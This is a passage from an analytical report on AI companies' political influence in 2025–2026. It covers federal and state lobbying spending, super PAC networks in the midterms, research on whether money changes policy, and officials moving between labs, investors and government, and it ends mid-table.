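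Other published figures have the same problem. The Washington Examiner reports that Anthropic spent $1.18 million and $1.1 million in the last two quarters of 2025, well above the sums in Anthropic's filings. Ithildin puts OpenAI's spending from 2023 to 2025 at $5.01 million based on the company's own reports, and at $6.95 million with three outside firms included. If the 22% growth figure is right and applies to the companies' own second-quarter sums, the three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

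The older technology companies still spend more:

| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $5.99 million |
| Google (2025 figure for its parent, Alphabet) | $13.10 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $4.90 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.13 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.20 million |

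The 2025 totals for the four larger companies are Bloomberg's, as reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which adds that Meta outspent every other company in any industry. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures for Meta, Google and Microsoft. Issue One's figure for Alphabet that quarter is higher, at $5.3 million, probably because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries and not every count includes them all. Meta's spending barely changed in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). X, the social network that merged with xAI in 2025, reported only $190,000 for the second quarter.

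Meta and Google also lobby on child safety, privacy and much else, and they don't have to disclose how much of their lobbying money they spent on AI. Their totals are therefore an upper limit on what they spent on AI policy through registered lobbying.

Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, up from 307 in the first. Alphabet had 111 and Meta 86. Thirty-one of the 324 worked at outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, which would make it easier for those companies to coordinate.

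Many organizations besides the labs lobby on AI. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on it at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Software and services companies employed only 30% of them. Bloomberg Government found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, though it counted the whole fee even when a lobbying report listed other topics besides AI. Some clients were opponents of the labs. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million.

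### Small change for the companies

OpenAI's lobbying spending has grown fast, but it is tiny relative to the company's revenue, which has grown faster. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore spent 48 cents on federal lobbying per $1,000 of revenue in 2024 and 23 cents in 2025. Sacra, an investor-research site, estimates revenue of $12.4 billion for the first half of 2026, which would put the figure at 18 cents. In 2025, OpenAI spent about 1,900 times as much on sales and marketing as on lobbying.

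Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's first profitable quarter came with a $66.3bn net loss*, reports. Its lobbying that quarter cost about 0.2% of that. (The net loss came from accounting charges on convertible notes.)

Both companies could easily afford ten times as many lobbyists but don't hire them, which suggests that something other than money limits what lobbying can do for them. On Hall and Deardorff's theory, the limit would be the number of powerful allies they have in Congress and the time those allies can spare.

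### What the labs want

The topics on which OpenAI reports lobbying have stayed much the same: AI, copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. Copyright matters to it because musicians, publishers and others have sued AI companies for training models on their work. It also needs power and permits for large data centres.

Anthropic's list is longer and more closely tied to its disputes with the government. In early 2026 the company was fighting the Defense Department over which military uses of its models it could forbid. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for that period included defence procurement, "supply chain risk" and "acceptable use policy", the subjects of that dispute. Anthropic's next report added AI oversight and several bills on military AI. That report also covers export controls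 and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

The two companies' aims differ most clearly in Illinois, where they backed competing bills in spring 2026. Munis describes both. OpenAI supported a bill under which developers of frontier models would not be liable for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would make developers publish safety and child protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people.

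Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's bill is a counterexample, although a company can support one rule and resist a stricter one. Settling the question would require knowing each company's position on each bill, which companies don't have to report on the federal form.

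The labs agree more on who should make the rules. The major companies prefer one federal standard to fifty state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. The article quotes a lobbyist who compares the work in the states to Whac-a-Mole.

### State capitals and Brussels

The federal Act doesn't cover lobbying of state governments, so the sums above exclude spending on the fights in Illinois, California and New York. Each state has its own rules, and nobody publishes a reliable national total for AI. State spending can briefly exceed federal spending. Google reported nearly $11 million of lobbying in California between July and September 2024, most of it while fighting a bill that would have made platforms pay for news. That is about three times what it spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

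The European Union requires less detail than the United States about lobbying spending but more about meetings. A company that wants to meet a European commissioner must first join the EU's Transparency Register, where it gives its yearly lobbying costs as a range. Commissioners and their advisers must publish whom they met and on what subject, and since 2025 so must managers throughout the Commission. The public can therefore find out that a lab met a particular official about the AI Act, whereas US disclosures name the agency a lab contacted, such as the Commerce Department, but not the official.

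Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, added up the register's figures in October 2025. They found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. The companies estimate these costs themselves, and only part of the lobbying concerns AI.

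Britain's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients. A lab that sends its own staff to see a minister doesn't have to join it, though the government publishes lists of ministers' meetings.

### What lobbying achieves

Nobody has yet measured the effect of lobbying on AI policy separately from other influences. The best evidence comes from other industries.

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 federal policy issues between 1999 and 2002. They asked a random sample of lobbyists what they were working on, then interviewed people on every side and tracked the outcomes. After two years, policy had not changed on about six issues in ten. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time.

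Money may still matter. Each side usually included both rich and poor groups, so rich groups often opposed each other. Baumgartner and colleagues also argue that existing policy already reflects the advantages of groups that were powerful in the past, and that keeping it is easier than changing it.

There is little federal law on frontier models, so if Congress usually does nothing, as their finding suggests, a lab that opposes compulsory testing will usually get its way whether or not it lobbies, while a lab that asks for testing has to overcome the same inertia. The inertia works against the industry on federal preemption of state laws. In 2025 Trump's allies in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but had to drop the measure at the last minute. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws, which gave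 the companies part of what Congress had refused.

Companies may have more success lobbying for narrow benefits that few outsiders notice. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Brian Richter, Krislert Samphantharak and Jeffrey Timmons, 2009) linked the lobbying reports of publicly traded American companies to their accounts. Companies that spent more on lobbying in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. The estimates imply that an extra dollar of lobbying saved the average company that lobbied roughly $6 to $20 in tax. But a company that expects a tax break may hire lobbyists to secure the details, so some of the saving might have come without lobbying.

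Karam Kang tried to address that problem in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). Kang collected data on energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying on it, then estimated a model in which companies on both sides decide how much to spend based on what they stand to gain. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy became law, yet the estimated average return on lobbying spending was more than 130%. This estimate depends on how well the model describes companies' behavior.

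### How a tiny effect can pay

Suppose a proposed testing rule would cost a lab $500 million and has a 10% chance of becoming law. The lab spends $2 million on lobbying, which lowers the chance to 9%. The expected gain is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, which is $2.50 for each dollar spent. Yet the lobbying changes the outcome in only one case in 100. The rule would have failed anyway in 90 cases, and it passes despite the lobbying in the other nine.

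This effect would be very hard to detect. A researcher would need more than 10,000 bills with lobbying, and as many comparable bills without it, to have a good chance of telling a 10% pass rate from a 9% one. The Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, so a study of those bills that found no effect would be poor evidence that the lobbying was wasted.

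The labs can easily have enough at stake to justify their lobbying spending. OpenAI took in about $74 million a day in the second quarter of 2026 and spent less than half an hour's revenue on lobbying that quarter. If a government delay would cost OpenAI $100 million, that spending would pay for itself by making the delay just over one percentage point less likely.

Kang's figure is an average over all the money spent, so it doesn't show what another dollar would have earned. The first $1 million may pay for meetings with the few legislators who matter, and the next million may add very little. That could explain why companies don't spend more despite high average returns.

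### Why spending is a poor measure of influence

Companies often lobby hardest when they are in trouble. Anthropic outspent OpenAI by $1.3 million in the first half of 2026, while it was in a dispute with the Defense Department. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and it had to take models offline. These disputes probably caused the spending, so comparing spending with results over those months could give the false impression that lobbying had harmed the company.

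A company may hardly need to lobby officials who already agree with it, since they will act on their own. Rival labs' spending can also cancel out when they lobby for opposing outcomes.

Issue One draws a firmer conclusion from the record, arguing that the industry's access has "bought protection". It cites a White House intervention that spared Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. If the account is right, the two men received a valuable favour. But it can't be attributed to lobbying alone, because their companies had also given money and dealt personally with the President, and the White House may have had its own reasons.

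Registered lobbying is a small part of what the industry spends on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to election groups before the 2026 midterms. That is about 30 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

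## Political donations

Election money helps or hurts the President and members of Congress, who have authority over the officials who test AI models. It doesn't reach those officials themselves, so a donation affects oversight only if it changes who is elected or how they use their office.

### Ways to give

A company may not give money to a candidate for Congress. In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Donors who want to spend millions do so in other ways.

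The main channel for political donations is the super PAC. Since 2010, when the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United*, companies and individuals have been able to give these committees as much as they like. A super PAC must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, who its donors are and whom it pays.

Nonprofit advocacy groups offer donors more privacy because they don't have to name them. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, these groups can still run "issue ads" that praise or criticise a candidate by name. If an ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", the group only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised. A nonprofit can also pass money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor. Election work can't be a nonprofit's primary activity, which usually means it must stay below half of the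 group's spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

Federal law bans government contractors from contributing to federal campaigns. Most of the labs sell to the government, which may be why their executives and investors appear in super PAC filings more often than the labs do.

A president can also collect money outside a campaign. No law limits gifts to an inaugural committee, and Trump abandoned the custom of setting a voluntary limit, according to Campaign Legal Center. His 2025 committee reported $1 million each from Google, Meta and Nvidia, $750,000 from Microsoft, and $1 million from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who gave in his own name. The White House's list of donors to the President's new ballroom includes Google, Meta and Microsoft but doesn't give amounts. Some of the money came from settlements of lawsuits that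 Trump had brought against Meta and Google's YouTube for suspending his accounts. Meta's settlement included $22 million for his presidential library, and YouTube's included $22 million for the ballroom.

MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, raised $200 million in the eight months after his re-election, almost all from donors of $1 million or more, according to the Brennan Center. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna later gave the PAC $25 million. Trump had already won and can't run again, so gifts like these are more likely meant to gain access or goodwill than to influence who becomes president. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spent about $290 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, though his rocket and car companies also had large stakes in the result.

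### The two networks

Two networks of super PACs and nonprofits did most of the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that would override state laws. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. It later added Building the Future, which supports candidates who favour data centres. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI.

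Public First started months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, has three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans).

The table separates the labs' own money from that of their staff and investors. It draws on Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and on Transformer's tracker of staff donations. For Meta, it draws on *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned website.

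| Recipient | From a lab | From lab executives and staff | From investors and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | None reported | $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; $850,000 from the investor Ron Conway, a company linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity |
| Public First's super PACs | None reported | About $3.4 million from Anthropic staff, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei | About $15 million from unnamed donors, through Public First Action |
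| Public First Action | $40 million from Anthropic, not for elections | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Meta's state committees | At least $65 million from Meta | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI gave nothing to Leading the Future, and in June 2026 it said that no outside political group spoke for the company. Brockman has described his gift as personal. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that some OpenAI employees nevertheless saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. A group of them later promised more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

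Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's receipts at $80.8 million. That total seems to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to the lead committee and again when the committee passed it to Think Big, so donors gave about $75.9 million. By late November the network had spent $37.3 million on 50 federal races: $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.3 million supporting Democrats and $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores. It had just over $20 million left. The other $18 million or so must have gone to costs outside those races, such as staff and state campaigns.

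Public First's super PACs had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by 22 October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

Anthropic is Public First's largest known donor, but it probably supplied less than half of the money. Anthropic (2026) confirms that it gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group said it had raised that amount by the end of June. The July gift brings the total to at least $100 million, of which Anthropic gave at most 40%.

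Neither of Anthropic's gifts may be used to influence an election. Anthropic revealed this restriction on the first gift only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on contributions by government contractors. Until then, many news outlets had assumed that Anthropic was paying for campaign ads, an assumption that made Public First look like a stronger opponent than it was.

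The restriction doesn't completely separate Anthropic's money from elections. If election work must stay below half of the nonprofit's spending, $40 million spent on public education allows almost $40 million of election spending funded by other donors. Those donors are mostly unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that the nonprofit passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs early in the year, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported nearly $10 million more between April and June. So about two-thirds of what Public First's super PACs spent came from donors whom voters can't identify. Public First's network, which campaigns for transparency, discloses less about its donors than Leading the Future's super PACs do, though Build American AI doesn't name its donors either.

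### Why the announced total was so much larger than the filings

In January 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. The federal filings showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Leading the Future hasn't published a breakdown, but two kinds of money could explain nearly all of the $74.2 million fundraising gap.

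The announced cash exceeded the cash reported to the FEC by $20.4 million. The nonprofit, which doesn't file with the FEC, probably held the difference.

The rest could be money that was promised but not yet given. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz gave a second $25 million in February 2026, after the period the announcement covered. Adding the two 2026 sums and the nonprofit's cash to the $50.8 million in the filings gives $121.2 million. That total excludes a few million dollars that the nonprofit had probably already spent.

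A later announcement supports this explanation. In April the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That was about $15 million more than its January total, but the super PAC alone had taken in $25 million in the meantime, so the January total probably already included some of that $25 million.

The Brockmans never gave the second $25 million they had promised. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction. If the January total included that promise, the network never received a fifth of the money it reported. But a politician deciding whether to oppose the network would have heard the larger number.

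### Payments through two Delaware companies

In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center (2026), which campaigns for stricter election finance rules, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission against Think Big and American Mission. Lantern Production Consultants LLC had received 96.8% of Think Big's spending, and Summit Ridge Media Group LLC had received 94.4% of American Mission's. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for services as different as television ads, text messages and banking fees.

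According to the complaint, these companies only pass the money on to the firms that do the work. If so, the super PACs must name those firms. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports, citing The Intercept, that by late October $21.3 million had gone through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal.

The arrangement hides the names of the consultants and advertisers, though not who gave the money or which candidates it helped. Those names matter because a consultant who works for both a super PAC and a candidate could carry plans between them, which would break the ban on coordination. Nobody has shown that this happened. The FEC is unlikely to find out soon, since it needs four commissioners to open an investigation and, as of May, had had fewer than four for more than a year, according to NOTUS.

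The complaint also overstates the network's funds. It lists $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, but Citation Needed treats these as the same $50 million.

### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of frontier models. He then ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, a Manhattan seat so Democratic that the primary effectively decides the winner. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat him.

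*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $13.2 million for him. Other groups that favour AI safety rules also backed him, and their spending brings the total to the $27 million reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

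Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. No AI company spent heavily on him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that he had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

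Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but it would be hard to show that the group's money caused his defeat. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin was on Bores's side, and Public First's $13.2 million must have accounted for some of that rise.

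Even if the attacks cost Bores the seat, the winner also supported the law. The attacks could still have been worthwhile as a warning to others. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Brad Carson, one of Public First's founders, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", according to an article carried by Encode AI, and credited pressure from his network with making OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future.

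### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Some reports give a much larger figure of $250 million because they include the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that crypto groups spent about $170 million of it. The day after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. But $64 million of that was crypto money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio, and only about $7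 million came from AI groups.

The main competitive races with AI money, and the Ohio race for comparison, went as follows:

| Race | AI money | Crypto money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future) | $810,000 for Rogers | Rogers lost |
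| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | None listed | Collins lost |
| Alabama District 2 | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary (Public First) | Over $200,000 on the same side | Marques lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary (Leading the Future); $612,000 against her later (Guardrails Alliance) | None listed | Buckhout lost |
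| Colorado District 8 | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First); $977,000 for his opponent in the primary (You Can Push Back) | None listed | Evans lost |
| Ohio Senate | None listed | $64 million against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. You Can Push Back is a super PAC that campaigns mainly for AI regulation, although its funder, Chris Larsen, made his fortune in crypto.

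Both AI networks lost races. Marques, whom Public First had supported, lost in a district that had been redrawn to favour his party. In Colorado and North Carolina, the groups that want stricter rules got the results they had spent money to achieve. Most of the losers in the table were Republicans in a good year for Democrats, so their defeats are weak evidence that voters were punishing candidates backed by AI money. The defeats also don't show that the money had no effect, since Graham might have lost by more without it.

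### Why a high win rate can mean little

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on, backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White's breakdown shows that it won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of 18 competitive races, about what chance would give. Roughly half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

A super PAC's win rate is evidence that it influenced elections only if the rate is higher than forecasts would have predicted without its money. If a super PAC spends $100,000 supporting each of 50 candidates who already have a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 47 or 48 wins without changing any result.

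According to White's *Election results*, crypto and AI groups achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of their primary money went to the winning side. They did worse in their most expensive contests than in their cheaper ones.

Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The network spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats. Spending in safe seats is unlikely to change who wins, but it may earn goodwill from future members of Congress.

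### Choosing winners

Political donations could shape AI policy by helping to elect friendlier officials. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), Steven Levitt estimated how much spending changes the vote in House races. Strong candidates attract both money and votes, so simply comparing spending with vote share overstates the effect of money. Levitt instead compared races in which the same two candidates had faced each other more than once, which kept their personal qualities roughly constant. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by at most about a third of a percentage point.

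In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact such as canvassing and mail. Their best estimate of its average effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

The 2026 results fit this research. They weaken the claim that AI money can decide competitive general elections, though only a few such races drew much of that money. They are less informative about primaries, where an unknown candidate may gain a lot from a few hundred thousand dollars. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, who went on to win a Republican primary in Texas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober may have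 won anyway, but voters who dislike the AI industry would have had no reason to hold this ad against him.

### Buying access

A donor may instead want the winner's time. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, published as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. Each request described them, at random, as either "local campaign donors" or "local constituents". When the request called them donors, 12.5% of offices provided a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% when it called them constituents.

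Because the wording was assigned at random, the difference can't have come from donors choosing politicians who already liked them. But these percentages represent only about a dozen meetings, and the experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed any votes. It also tested ordinary donors, whereas a lab's chief executive can probably get a meeting without giving anything.

Other evidence shows that donors try to buy access. *The Financial Incumbency Advantage* (2014), by Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall, compared parties that had barely won a seat with parties that had barely lost one. Winning raised a party's share of donations in the next race for that seat by 20 to 25 percentage points, and much of the increase came from interest groups that want access to whoever is in office.

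If donations buy access to members of Congress, Leading the Future's spending on safe seats was sensible. The favourites it backed will be in Congress in 2027, and they know from public filings who helped them. The election results therefore don't test whether donations buy access. A fair test would compare members who received AI money with similar members who didn't, looking at whom they meet and which amendments they offer. The meetings will be hard to study because members don't have to publish a list of them.

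Access would also fit Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as help for allies. But it is much less certain that a meeting leads to a change in policy. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed nearly 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite effect to the one the donor wanted. The paper's own analysis found that a legislator's party, beliefs and constituents explained votes far better than donations did.

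Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is a form of participation, like joining a club or supporting a cause, rather than an investment. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. If donations bought policy at a good price, they argued, companies would have given far more, yet most corporate political action committees gave well below the legal limit.

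That conclusion fits a researcher at Anthropic who donates out of concern about AI safety better than it fits Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm has a large financial stake in AI policy. The study also predates super PACs, so its evidence comes from donations that the law kept small.

### Deterring legislators

Companies may have another reason for giving so little. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan argue in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) that an interest group can influence politicians by threatening to fund their opponents. If the threat works, the group never has to pay, so the donations on record reflect only a small part of its influence.

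A legislator stays quiet about a safety bill if the expected drop in their chance of re-election from supporting it, p × d, is greater than t, the largest drop they would accept for the sake of the bill. Here p is the chance that a network attacks a legislator who supports the bill, and d is the amount by which an attack would lower their chance of re-election.

Suppose a legislator who supports a bill has a 10% chance of being attacked for it, and an attack would lower their chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Supporting the bill then lowers that chance by 2 points on average, which is enough to silence a legislator who would accept a loss of only 1 point. If an attack would do just 5 points of damage, the expected loss falls to half a point and the same legislator supports the bill. A few expensive attacks can affect hundreds of legislators by changing how likely they think an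 attack is and how much damage they expect it to do.

The crypto industry seemed to have scared lawmakers with its political spending in 2024. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the industry, spent heavily against Sherrod Brown, a senator critical of crypto, and he lost. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In July 2025 Congress passed the industry's favoured law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, with votes from many Democrats. Some of them may have voted for it out of fear, but some supported it on its merits. Brown returned to the Senate in 2026 despite $64 million spent against him, which should make lawmakers less afraid of such threats.

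For AI, the New York race probably raised legislators' estimate of p, since Leading the Future showed that it would single out a legislator for writing a safety law. It may have lowered their estimate of d, because the attacks made Bores famous and his seat went to another supporter of regulation. Accepting AI money may also be risky. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. But the Guardrails Alliance paid for that poll, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote.

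Some politicians have openly defied the industry and done well. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill under pressure from the White House, criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and won his race for the state Senate in June. But legislators who drop a bill for fear of being attacked rarely say so, which makes successful threats much harder to find than cases of defiance.

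The 2026 results weaken the idea that candidates attacked by an AI super PAC usually lose, but they don't test whether the possibility of an attack keeps legislators quiet. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would pay for only about two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores, but legislators can't be sure they won't be targets. Votes in the next Congress could help show whether this deters them. If retiring members, who have nothing to fear from attack ads, support AI safety bills more often than similar colleagues who are running again, deterrence would be one plausible explanation.

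## Staff who move between labs, investors and government

Election money goes to politicians, but a company can offer a job to anyone in government, including the advisers who draft orders and the officials who test models. Investors and executives have also moved into government, where they have held several of the Trump administration's most important AI posts. Some kept their businesses while serving.

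### Who joined the government

| Person | Tie to the AI industry | Government post | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, with more than 400 AI-related stakes | White House AI and crypto adviser, January 2025 to March 2026 | Co-chairs the President's science council |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI policy adviser, January 2025 to June 2026 | Raising a venture fund |
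| Michael Kratsios | Former managing director of Scale AI, which prepares training data for labs | Director of the White House science office since March 2025 | In post |
| Emil Michael | Investor and former Uber executive | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering since May 2025 | In post |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI, which he kept | Led the cost-cutting project DOGE, January to May 2025 | Outside government |
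| Chris Fall | Came from MITRE, a research nonprofit | Director of CAISI, April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman | Came from Purdue University | Acting director of CAISI since July 2026 | In post |

Sacks lost his formal post but kept much of his influence. He co-chairs the science council on which Zuckerberg, Huang and Andreessen sit. Twelve of its 13 members are executives or investors with large AI interests, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile from a group that campaigns against industry appointees. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks attended official briefings in May and then urged Trump not to sign a draft order on testing models. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as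 a top Trump adviser on AI.

Krishnan helped shape the administration's AI Action Plan. He left to start an institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). By October he was seeking about $500 million to invest in AI companies (The Information, *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*). Such a fund would benefit from the light regulation he worked for in government. But he came from a firm that already opposed heavy regulation, so he may have given the same advice with no fund in mind.

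Meta agreed in June 2025 to pay around $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, Kratsios's former employer, according to Axios (2025). In about April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI, according to the report that Reuters relayed. A former Scale AI executive therefore has a say over the office that tests Meta's models. Nobody has shown that he used this influence to help Meta.

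The people who have led CAISI under Trump came from outside the labs. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but replaced him with Fall before Burns had finished the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall had spent nearly four years at MITRE, according to MeriTalk, and had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). Raman, who also heads CAISI's parent institute, is an engineer known for work on microscopes and human biomechanics, according to the standards body ANSI (2026). Fall and Raman had no obvious reason to favour a lab, but they had to rely on people who had built frontier models because they had not built one themselves.

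In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year while keeping their company jobs. The Army promised to keep them away from decisions that could benefit their employers. That is easier for a single contract than for general advice, because an officer who persuades the Army that it needs more AI helps every company that sells it.

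### Who left for the companies

| Person | Public post | Company post |
|---|---|---|
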